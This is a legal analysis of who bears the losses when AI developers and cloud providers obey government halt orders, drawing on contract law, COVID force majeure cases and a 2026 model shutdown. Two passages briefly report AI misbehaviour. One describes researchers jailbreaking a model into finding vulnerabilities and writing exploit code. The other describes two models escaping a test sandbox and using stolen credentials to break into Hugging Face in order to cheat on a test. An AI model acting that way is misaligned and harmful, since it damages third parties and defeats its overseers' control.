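# Liability protection for AI developers and cloud providers that comply with a government halt order

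## What is a halt order, and who loses when a firm obeys one?

A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the training, deployment or internal use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Deployment means giving people access to the model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. Internal use is use by the developer's own staff.

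A developer that obeys a halt order may leave customers without a service they paid for, owe money for computing capacity it can no longer use, and lose value for its shareholders. Some of the people who lose money may sue, and many of them have contracts with the firm rather than with the government.

The order has to be binding, because governments also make voluntary requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the Trump administration asked Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to voluntarily take one of them off the market. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers after a government request, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. A firm that agrees to a request has made a business decision, even if it was pressured,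 and a rule that protects firms for obeying orders would not clearly cover it.

Orders also differ in how much they stop.

| Degree of halt | What the firm must do | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Cap the speed or number of requests | Heavy users, whose work slows down |
| Disabling a capability | Block one kind of task and leave the rest | Customers who bought the model for that task |
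| Cutting off users | Refuse access to a class of people or organisations | The excluded group, and everyone else if the firm cannot tell them apart |
| Stopping training | Suspend work on a model not yet on sale | The developer, its computing suppliers and its investors |
| Full shutdown | Withdraw the model from everyone, its own staff included | All of the above |

### The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

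The one well-documented American case began as a cutoff for some users, but within hours two models were withdrawn from all users.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

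On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account of a copy of the letter, he required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction beyond citing export-control laws. US export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed" export), so the requirement applied to non-citizens in American offices, including Anthropic's own employees.

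Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane put the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening and left its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

The passages of Lutnick's order that Bloomberg quoted did not tell Anthropic to stop serving American citizens in the United States, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) states that the order did not require a general public shutdown. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

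American customers lost Fable 5 that evening because the order was about other people and Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. How much this matters in law is a question for the contract cases. As a factual explanation, it is very strong for the first evening but somewhat weaker for the third week, by which time a company could presumably have checked some passports. Even then the task was hard, because the people using an American company's business account may not be American. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that foreign employees and contractors can also reach a model through internal tools that call it, and that such use may count as an export too.

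Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026) that they understood his letter to be an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular item needs an export licence. They said such a notice could also substantially restrict the use of AI models inside the United States. They asked whether the department had told Anthropic the facts behind its concern and given it a chance to fix the problem first.

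Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named entities. According to Bove, the recipients included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, so customers got back a slightly less useful model (second row of the table above).

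The justification for the order is still disputed. Anthropic tested the jailbreak on older and weaker models, its own and competitors', and reported that those models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Still, any discussion of who bears the losses from a halt order has to consider that the order may be mistaken, because a firm facing criminal penalties will obey a mistaken order just as quickly as a sound one. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

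Anthropic did not mention refunds, service credits or lawsuits in either of its two statements. It apologised to customers on 12 June and thanked them for their patience on 30 June. The "usage credits" in the second statement are usage that subscribers pay for, not compensation. Customers may have negotiated compensation privately, which the company's announcements would not necessarily show.

### Who loses, and what

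**Customers** are the largest group affected. Anthropic described the recalled model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". An individual subscriber loses at most part of a month's fee. A business that built a process around the model has to move it to another model, retest it and explain the delay. Some losses are hard to price, such as the setback to US allies' cyber capabilities that Axios noted.

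**Firms that build on the model** sell products that send requests to it. If the model disappears, those products stop working or get worse, and customers complain to the firms that sold them. Anthropic announced, for example, that Tata Consultancy Services had agreed to build Claude-powered products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. A bank that buys such a product may have no contract with Anthropic at all. The firm in the middle can lose profits worth many times what it paid for access. These lost profits are a consequential loss, meaning a loss that follows from a breach beyond the value of the service itself. National Law Review warned in June that software set to adopt the newest model automatically could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should. Spencer Fane points out that the government and Anthropic settled everything between themselves,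 without notifying the commercial licensees whose operations relied on the models.

**Cloud providers** resell models to their own customers, so they can face complaints about a halt that someone else carried out. Fable 5 was sold through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it gave a date for its own products but promised the cloud platforms only that access would follow as quickly as possible. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a statute that protected only "the recipient of the order" might not protect a cloud provider that only lost its supply. In other cases, the government might directly tell a cloud provider to stop running a developer's model on its machines. The provider would then be breaking a contract, and the developer would be among those harmed.

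**The developer** loses sales while the model is off, and trust afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, citing the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. That is about $90 million a day across all products. No public figure shows how much revenue the June shutdown cost. The prospectus lists the shutdown among the company's risks and warns that similar actions could recur and could significantly harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

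Meanwhile, the developer's costs continue, including what it owes its **chip and data-centre partners**. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms that extend into 2029. The bill will be about $3.1 billion a month once all of that capacity is in place, which the company expects in December 2026. That is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year (about $2.7 billion), although revenue has been growing very fast. Under a separate agreement with Amazon, Anthropic has committed to at least $110 billion by April 2036. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, including $313.8 billion to $320 billion in purchase commitments (the article gives both figures).

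The contract determines who bears the cost of idle machines. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, so the developer bears the loss. At the SpaceXAI rate, the developer would owe about $1.8 billion in fees for an 18-day halt, the length of the June order. If the developer may suspend payment, the supplier bears the loss instead, and it may have borrowed to build the data centre. An order to stop training could hurt this group more than any other, since it would idle a lot of hardware even though customers would keep their service.

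**Investors** lose if the company's value falls. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, in its last funding round before the order, and had filed confidentially for a listing at the beginning of June. Bove thought the risk that the government could switch off the models at will might impede that listing. The harm seems not to have lasted, since by November the company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders of a listed company would have seen its share price fall the next trading day and could have documented their loss.

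One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). It also sells Anthropic computing capacity and resells Anthropic's models, and its researchers wrote the report that led to the order. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted a shutdown, but a law on who may sue over a halt has to account for claimants who contributed to it.

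The June halt was also a mild test of how much customers can lose. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days and Mythos 5 had gone only to a small number of partners, so few customers can have come to depend on either. A less powerful Claude model was available throughout. Losses would be far larger if thousands of firms had used the halted model for a year and its developer offered no substitute.

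### Four ways for the law to shift the loss

Suppose a software firm loses $1 million because an AI developer obeyed a halt order. The law could deal with the firm's claim in at least four ways.

- **Immunity from suit** bars the claim altogether, so that a court should dismiss it at an early stage and the software firm bears the $1 million.
- **A defence** is a ground that the developer must raise and usually prove in court; if it succeeds the software firm again bears the loss, but the developer has paid for the litigation and run the risk of losing it.
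- **An indemnity** leaves the claim alone and obliges someone else, here the government, to reimburse the developer for what it has to pay.
- **A compensation fund** is a pool of public or industry money that pays people who cannot sue, in full or in part, under rules fixed in advance.

A statute can combine immunity with a compensation fund. The software firm could then seek compensation for its losses, which immunity alone would not provide. The developer's position is the same in both cases, unless it has to pay into the fund.

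### Obeying an order and causing harm

Two kinds of immunity are easy to confuse in this debate. **Compliance immunity** frees a firm from liability for what it did or failed to do because it obeyed a government order. **Immunity for the underlying harm** frees a developer from liability for damage its AI system caused, whether or not a government had issued an order.

If a company whose product ran on Fable 5 sued Anthropic for the sales it lost between 12 June and 1 July, compliance immunity would block that kind of claim, because its complaint is that the model was switched off.

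The other kind of claim is for the underlying harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Spencer Fane, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then used stolen credentials, in order to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of the break-in, compliance immunity would not protect OpenAI, because the damage did not come from obeying an order. Only immunity for the underlying harm would defeat the claim. Damages for such harm could be far larger than losses from obeying an order. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing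 Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

A single emergency can produce both claims. A model does damage, the government orders the developer to shut it down, and the developer obeys. The victims of the damage sue, and so do the customers who lost the service. Compliance immunity should end the customers' suit and leave the victims' suit unaffected. A loosely drafted immunity could end both, for example by protecting a developer against all claims "relating to" a model under a halt order.

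The question concerns only the first kind of immunity. When a government orders an AI company to stop and the company obeys, should an emergency statute protect it from suits by those who lose money as a result, much as the PREP Act of 2005 protects those who make and distribute pandemic vaccines and drugs? Or should contracts and ordinary law decide who bears the loss? Bills on halting AI were pending in Congress in 2026. Anyone drafting such a protection would also have to decide whether "obeying" includes what Anthropic did to its American customers, whom the letter did not cover.

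## Can customers and contract partners win damages from a firm that obeys?

Customers and contract partners usually cannot win damages if the order was binding and the firm did nothing to provoke it. American contract law excuses a party when a government order stops it from performing, and AI companies' standard terms protect them further. Customers have a real chance if the developer's own conduct led to the order or if the developer switched off more than the order required. Computing suppliers have a much stronger claim than customers because they would be seeking payment for a service they kept providing.

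### What the law excuses without any special clause

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted in some form for sales of goods. Its § 2-615, reproduced in full in the Nebraska Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions*, excuses a seller's late delivery or non-delivery on either of two grounds. The first is that performance has become impracticable because of an event both sides had assumed would not happen, and the second is that the seller complied in good faith with a foreign or domestic government regulation or order, even if it later proves invalid. A developer under a halt order would rely on the second ground. The code's official commentary, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the section, explains what the seller must show.

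The firm must have received an order; a request it was free to refuse would not count. The commentary disregards technical differences between a law, a regulation and an order, so Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would count as much as a formal rule.

The seller must comply in good faith, which means it must honestly believe the order is valid. The best evidence of that belief is general acceptance of the order in the trade. The seller need not wait for a court to rule, and it keeps its excuse even if a court later strikes the order down. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for an AI company, which may have 90 minutes to comply and no chance to challenge the order first. The cybersecurity executives who called the June threat overstated were disputing whether the order was needed, not whether Anthropic believed it was lawful.

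A seller is excused only from obligations that the order prevents it from performing, and higher costs alone are not enough. A seller that can still supply part of what it promised must divide that part fairly among its customers and tell them promptly about the shortfall.

The seller must also not have assumed the risk. It may have done so expressly, by promising to deliver regardless of what the government did. According to the commentary, it may also have done so implicitly, if the danger was clear enough when the parties signed that a reasonable business would have treated it as part of the bargain.

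Access to a model through an API is closer to a service than to a good, so judge-made contract law would govern most disputes between an AI developer and its customers. Courts often take that law from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. *Excused Performance*, a teaching text on contracts, treats the Restatement's § 261 as the core rule. It ends a party's duty if an event makes performance impracticable, the parties had assumed the event would not occur, the party was not at fault, and neither the contract nor the circumstances put the risk on that party.

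Section 264 makes one of these elements easier to prove. If complying with a government order makes performance impracticable, the order automatically counts as an event the parties had assumed would not occur. The developer still has to show impracticability and lack of fault, and the customer can still argue that the contract put the risk on the developer. The law firm Reed Smith reads the rule more narrowly in *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020), as applying when the parties had little or no reason to expect that a change in the law would interfere.

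On the narrow reading, the excuse gets weaker as halt orders become more familiar. In 2025, few developers or customers could have expected the Commerce Department to take a commercial model off the market. Since June 2026, they have had good reason to consider that risk. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), Reed Smith partner Nikki Bhargava discussed why some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms that would let them shut a system down. A customer that signed after June 2026 could argue that the developer knew about the risk and accepted it by promising service without an exception for halt orders. Developers can address this by adding an exception, as the large ones have done. The argument is more dangerous for a smaller software company that builds on someone else's model and promised its own clients uninterrupted service.

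The limit on this excuse matters for Anthropic's American customers, whom the June letter did not cover. Anthropic would have to argue that obeying the order made it impracticable to serve them too. A court would very likely accept this for the first evening, but a hospital willing to certify that only US citizens would use its account, for example, could later fairly ask why Anthropic had not restored its service. The answer would depend on what checks were available, what they cost and whether the government would have accepted them. No published ruling applies the doctrine to an AI model, so this is a prediction from general principles.

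### If the developer brought the order on itself

Fault is the element most likely to cause a developer trouble. Under the traditional rule, as stated in the old treatise chapter *Discharge By Impossibility Of Performance*, an exercise of government authority releases a party from its promise, but impossibility that results from the party's own act does not. Windels Marx's *Excusable Non-Performance Due to COVID-19* quotes a similar test from New York, where the event must be beyond the party's control and "without its fault or negligence". Under the UCC commentary, the most specific of the three sources, a party that causes the government's action, or colludes in bringing it about, acts in bad faith and loses its excuse.

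These rules work well enough for a factory that a health inspector closes because the owner ignored rats. They are harder to apply to AI, because a government will nearly always issue a halt order because of something about the developer's own model. If that were enough to establish fault, developers could almost never use the excuse. A court would have to decide whether the developer had handled the model's dangerous capability with care.

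Customers' claims could fare very differently in the two episodes of summer 2026. If the government had ordered OpenAI to shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face, customers would have argued that OpenAI failed to contain a system it was testing for hacking ability, and that an order was a predictable result. That would be a fairly strong case for negligence. OpenAI would have replied that the models used a previously unknown software flaw.

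A customer of Fable 5 would have more difficulty. Its best evidence would be the new classifier. The customer would argue that if Anthropic could block the jailbreak within three weeks of the order, it could have done so before launch. But Anthropic learned of the technique only from the report, and if every undiscovered jailbreak counted as negligence, every developer would be negligent. Anthropic's finding that older models could identify the same vulnerabilities would also help its defense if independent experts confirmed it.

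Self-reporting is the most awkward case. A developer might discover that its model can do something dangerous, tell the government, and receive a halt order the next day. The developer would probably still be excused from performing its contracts, because the relevant sentence in the UCC commentary is about bad faith, such as a seller asking a friendly official for an order to get it out of a contract it regrets. An honest warning is the opposite of that. Read literally, though, the commentary removes the excuse because the developer's report caused the order, and a cautious lawyer would notice that wording before the company made its report.

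The same problem could affect Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the June order. A cloud customer could argue that Amazon caused the interruption it wanted to be excused for, but the customer would need evidence that the researchers had a purpose other than reporting a vulnerability.

Disputes over fault also make these cases expensive. Fault depends on safety tests, internal messages and what engineers knew and when, so a judge can seldom decide it from the first filings. A developer that took every sensible precaution might still spend two years proving it. Whether a statute should also protect a developer that was at fault is a separate question.

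### What the standard contracts add

These doctrines will not matter to most customers, because their contracts deal with suspension directly. Developers and cloud companies use four kinds of clause for this. A **force majeure clause** excuses a party when a listed outside event prevents performance. A **suspension clause** lets the supplier stop the service in certain circumstances. An **exclusion of consequential loss** rules out claims for lost profits, and a **liability cap** sets a maximum for any remaining claims.

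| | OpenAI with business customers | Anthropic with business customers | CoreWeave with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may the supplier suspend? | When the law requires it, among other grounds | On legal grounds, if costs would rise materially, or if a vendor cuts Anthropic off | When a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand, among other grounds |
| Can the customer claim lost profits? | No, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct and certain listed breaches | No | No, with exceptions similar to OpenAI's |
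| What is the cap? | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | 12 months of fees | A figure CoreWeave withheld from the public filing |

The first column comes from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas is an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Its *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) shows that the opening of the force majeure clause was still in place in August, and its *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* shows that the terms also still exclude lost profits and similar losses.

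OpenAI's force majeure clause lists "governmental action." This matters because New York courts typically apply such clauses only to the events the parties specified, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022). California law governs OpenAI's contracts with its American customers, but a developer that named government action would have a good position in either state.

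The suspension clause may protect OpenAI even better than the force majeure clause. Force majeure covers events beyond a party's reasonable control, so a customer can argue that OpenAI could have avoided the order by being more careful. The right to suspend when the law requires it has no such condition, and a company does not breach a contract by using a right the contract gives it, whatever led up to it. A customer could answer that a party may not rely on a situation it created, and a court might agree, but the contract's text favors OpenAI.

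Anthropic's terms, dated June 2025, are broader still. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a sentence that gives Anthropic "no liability" for any consequences of suspending service, including lost profits. One of the permitted grounds for suspension is a material increase in the cost of providing the service. This might cover the suspension of American customers in June, if checking every user's nationality would have been costly enough. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* describes a cap of 12 months of fees, which would apply to claims that the suspension clause did not bar.

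It is less clear whether the customer must keep paying. OpenAI's clause excuses both sides for events beyond their control, "except for payment obligations". Its fees are non-refundable and its minimum commitments non-cancellable, unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. OpenAI could argue that a customer who committed to $10 million a month owes that amount even for a month without service. The customer could respond that, under general contract law, a party does not have to pay for performance it never receives, even when the other side had a good excuse for not performing. That argument should succeed, since OpenAI's terms allow for exceptions required by law, but the customer might have to make it in arbitration.

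OpenAI's business customers must bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator and may not join class actions. If 25 or more claimants use the same lawyers for similar disputes, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50. Thousands of businesses with small losses would therefore find it hard to bring a mass lawsuit that might frighten a developer into delaying compliance.

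Customers further down the chain have even weaker claims. OpenAI's agreement gives outsiders no rights as beneficiaries, so a bank that bought a product built on GPT could not sue OpenAI under it. Negligence law generally gives little help for purely financial losses. The software company that sold the bank the product has also promised to cover OpenAI's costs in third-party lawsuits related to the software company's applications. If the bank did sue OpenAI over the lost service, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the software company, even though that company had lost the same service.

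Large customers can negotiate different terms. In OpenAI's agreement, the signed order form overrides the standard text. A company spending $100 million a year may well have obtained refunds, a higher cap or a promise of substitute service, but these contracts are mostly private.

### Two closure orders from 2020

Courts last dealt with sudden shutdown orders on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results are a reason not to treat force majeure as an automatic defence. HHR Art Law (2022) found that it had failed in most rulings up to that point. Two cases in which it succeeded show how much depends on the wording of the clause.

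In June 2019, the auction house Phillips agreed to sell a painting by Rudolf Stingel for the dealer JN Contemporary Art in May 2020, and guaranteed JN at least $5 million. Wharton Magazine's *Case Study Force Majeure Clauses* recounts that JN used the guarantee to obtain financing. New York's governor then restricted non-essential businesses. Phillips cancelled the auction, ended the contract under its force majeure clause and paid none of the $5 million. JN sued for breach of contract, among other claims.

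The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled for Phillips in March 2022. PropertyCasualty360's *COVID created circumstances beyond parties' reasonable control, court finds* (2022) quotes Judge Rosemary Pooler, who held that both the pandemic and the governor's orders were circumstances beyond the parties' reasonable control. The clause did not mention pandemics, but according to SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit COVID-19 Pandemic Triggers Contractual Force Majeure Clause*, the court considered the pandemic and the shutdown orders the same type of event as those the parties had listed.

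Justia's *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022) explains that the appeals court upheld the dismissal of JN's suit for failure to state a claim. An immunity would take effect at the same stage, so a well-drafted contract clause can sometimes end a lawsuit as early as a statute would. An AI developer might not get such an early dismissal. JN had asked for evidence on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but Judge Pooler saw no need to address the point, and nobody was suggesting that Phillips ran the laboratory. In a suit over a halted AI model, the defendant would have built the model itself, so the court might not be able to leave the origin of the problem undecided.

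*In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020) is closer to the problem of idle computing capacity. Hitz rented premises in Chicago and was in bankruptcy when the Illinois governor banned on-site dining on 16 March 2020. Its lease excused both sides from performing while government orders prevented or hindered them, but "lack of money" was not a ground, according to the clause as quoted on JD Supra. The landlord argued that Hitz had made poor decisions and chosen not to operate, according to Mayer Brown's *An Act of God, or Another Failing Restaurant?* (2020).

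Judge Cassling held that the order partly excused the rent for April, May and June, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Force Majeure Clause Cut an Illinois Debtor’s Rent by 75%* reports. Hitz still owed at least 25% of the rent because the governor had allowed takeaway and delivery, and Hitz estimated that the kitchen and carry-out area made up 25% of the floor space. Blank Rome's *Illinois Bankruptcy Court Holds Force Majeure Clause Excused Nonpayment of Rent* adds that the figure was preliminary, pending a hearing on the evidence. The March rent was due on the first of the month, before the order, so the clause did not excuse it.

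A developer with a data centre full of idle chips would like to be in the same position as Hitz. It could compare the halt to the closure of Hitz's dining room and offer to pay only for the share of the machines it could use for other models. But Loeb & Loeb's *Bankruptcy Court Holds COVID-19 Triggers Force Majeure Clause in Lease* (2020) points out that the Hitz lease did not exempt rent from the force majeure clause, while some other commercial leases do. Pillsbury's *COVID-19 Executive Order Triggers Lease's Force Majeure Clause* predicted that courts would confine the ruling to its facts and wording. The contract between OpenAI and CoreWeave does exempt payments from its force majeure clause.

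### Three positions a cloud provider can be in

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI shows how a large buyer and seller of AI computing divided the risk. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, filed the agreement with US securities regulators. The agreement dates from May 2025 and is governed by New York law. Ludlow reported that month, in *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (2025), that OpenAI would pay up to $4 billion through 2029 under a new deal. By September, the two companies' contracts were worth up to about $22.4 billion in total, according to CoreWeave (2025).

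**The provider cuts off a developer.** If the government orders CoreWeave, and not OpenAI, to stop running a model, CoreWeave may suspend the service without breaching the agreement, but only for as long as it has to. It must notify OpenAI immediately and use its best efforts to resume. OpenAI owes no fees for the service it does not get, so CoreWeave bears the loss, unless the suspension results *solely* from OpenAI's breach of the agreement. That exception is hard to meet, because a halt order also results from a decision by the government.

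CoreWeave could lose much more than the fees for the period of the halt. If a force majeure event interrupts the service for 30 consecutive days, OpenAI may terminate the affected order and recover unused prepayments. A six-week halt order directed at the data centre could therefore let OpenAI leave a commitment running for years. OpenAI would have a good commercial reason to do so if computing prices had fallen since the parties signed. CoreWeave could be left with the debt for equipment it had built for OpenAI.

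A developer's terms may cover what happens to its customers when the developer is cut off. Anthropic's suspension clause, for example, applies when a vendor stops supplying something Anthropic needs. A government order could therefore lead a cloud provider to suspend Anthropic, and Anthropic to suspend its customers, without anyone breaching a contract, and the last business in the chain would bear the loss.

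**The provider cuts off customers who reach the model through its platform.** The provider has lost its only source of the model, so a court might apply by analogy a rule for goods in the UCC commentary. If both sides understood that the goods would come from one particular source, and that source fails, the seller is excused provided it took proper care to secure its supply. In return, the seller must give the buyer its own claims against the source. A bank using Claude through a cloud platform might therefore receive Amazon's or Google's claim against Anthropic, though that claim would be worth little if Anthropic were also excused.

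The bank may also have a direct contract with Anthropic. Under the Anthropic (2024) terms for Google's Vertex platform, the customer's agreement for using Claude was with Anthropic. A customer with both contracts could complain to both companies about the same outage, and each could point to different exclusions.

**If the government orders the developer to stop but leaves the data centre alone, the developer still owes the provider for capacity it can no longer use.** CoreWeave's machines would be running and available, and OpenAI's only remaining duty would be to pay. Neither the force majeure clause nor the liability cap changes payment obligations. The agreement reduces fees for services CoreWeave does not perform, but in this case CoreWeave would be performing.

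General contract law would not help the developer much either. A halt order does not make payment impracticable, so the developer would have to rely on frustration of purpose, a related doctrine that covers a party that can still perform but has lost its reason for doing so. Under the UCC commentary, a manufacturer that orders fuel or raw materials must normally pay for them even if its plant stops, because a general supply contract does not depend on the buyer staying in business. The commentary makes an exception where both sides understood that the purchase was for one specific venture, such as a subcontract under a military contract that the government might cancel. A developer that rented a cluster for a single named training run could try to use this exception. A developer that rented general capacity through 2029 would struggle to argue that pausing one model for some weeks defeated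 the contract's purpose.

The developer could also use the machines for other work, since an order about one model would normally leave it free to run its others. This would waste less capacity, but the developer would still owe the same amount.

### A 45-day halt in numbers

A hypothetical developer receives a binding order to withdraw its main model for 45 days. One customer pays it $120 million a year, or about $14.8 million for 45 days of service. The customer also loses $50 million in profits because its own product stops working. A replacement model would cost the customer 20% more, or about $3 million extra. The developer rents computing capacity on a take-or-pay contract for $3 billion a year, or about $370 million for the 45 days. In this example, the customer contract follows OpenAI's standard terms, the computing contract follows CoreWeave's, and the order affects only the developer.

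| Loss | Developer not at fault | Ordinary negligence led to the order | Gross negligence led to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.8M of undelivered service | Developer, which should not be able to charge for it | Developer | Developer |
| $3M extra for a replacement | Customer | Possibly the developer | Developer, if it breached the contract |
| $50M of lost profits | Customer | Customer | Developer, if it breached the contract |
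| $370M of computing capacity | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Most the developer can lose | About $385M | About $388M | About $438M |

In the no-fault column, the customer wins no damages. It gets a refund for the missing 45 days, or does not have to pay for them, and absorbs the other $53 million of its loss. The developer's loss is almost entirely the computing bill.

The middle column changes little, because ordinary negligence does not lift the exclusion of lost profits. The customer could claim the extra cost of a replacement, which usually counts as a direct loss, but it would first have to defeat the clause that lets the developer suspend service when the law requires it. Given that obstacle, a $3 million claim is probably not worth arbitrating.

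Gross negligence makes the case worth bringing because it removes both the exclusion of lost profits and the cap on damages. The cap would not have protected the developer anyway, since the customer had paid $120 million in the previous year and is claiming only $50 million. The developer's only protection against that claim is the exclusion. With a hundred such customers, the amount in dispute would be $5 billion, and the customers' lawyers would have a strong reason to look for evidence that the developer had been reckless.

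If the government had sent the order to the data centre, the computing supplier would bear the $370 million instead of the developer, and the developer could probably cancel after the thirtieth day. Who paid would therefore depend on which company received the order, even though the economic event would be the same. Under a clause like the one in the Hitz lease, a developer that could still use a quarter of the capacity would owe about $92 million, and the supplier would bear the rest.

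On these figures, a statute that made the developer immune from customers' claims for obeying the order would save it nothing in damages when it was not at fault. The immunity would reduce legal costs and make the outcome more certain where existing law is unclear: widely expected orders, shutdowns wider than the order, warnings that led to the order, and contracts that omit government action. This may be worthwhile, particularly for firms too small to have written good terms. A grossly negligent developer would benefit most, because it would escape the $50 million claim unless the statute made an exception.

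Immunity from damages would not remove the obligation to pay the $370 million, which is a debt for a service the supplier delivered. Congress would have to suspend the payments themselves, and the supplier and its lenders would then need relief too. Immunity would not shift the customer's $50 million loss either. The customer already bears that loss in most cases under present law, and would continue to do so unless the government or an industry fund covered it.

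## Can investors sue over a halt?

Shareholders who sue a company for obeying a halt order will almost certainly lose, but they can win if they sue it for misleading investors before the order. Damages in the second kind of suit could exceed anything customers could claim. Both kinds would follow the same fall in the share price, so a statute barring every "shareholder claim arising from a halt order" would block both.

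### The decision to obey

Suppose a listed developer withdraws its main model under a halt order and its share price falls by a fifth. A shareholder who thinks the directors should have refused must sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, because the company suffered the loss and would receive any damages. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and most other large American companies, the shareholder must usually show that at least half the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The shareholder must then overcome the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, and do not consider whether their decision was wise.

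Obeying a binding order is easier to defend than most business decisions, because the directors have no lawful alternative. The usual authority is *In re Massey Energy*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2011. An explosion at one of Massey's coal mines had killed 29 miners, and shareholders alleged that the directors had let managers treat safety violations as a cost of doing business. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors are disloyal to the company if they knowingly make it break the law, even if they sincerely expect that to be more profitable. He denied the shareholders' request to block Massey's sale to a competitor, but thought their claims against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

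Strine's description would fit directors who kept the model running because they had calculated that the fines for ignoring a halt order would be smaller than the lost sales, but not directors who obeyed the order.

*Massey* is less helpful to directors when the company had a choice, for example because it agreed to a voluntary request, stopped more than the order required (as Anthropic did in June 2026), or decided not to challenge a doubtful order in court. The directors would then have to rely on the business judgment rule, which should normally be enough. Whether the government issued an order or a request therefore matters much less for investor suits than for contract claims.

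Anthropic's directors have some extra protection because the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Under the Delaware statute, directors who strike that balance meet their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Withdrawing a model for 18 days at the government's insistence would easily meet that test.

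### Which AI companies have public shareholders

Anthropic had no public shareholders in June, but it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders who dislike how the board handles a halt can sell their shares or sue. They cannot replace the board, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and a trust set up to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors.

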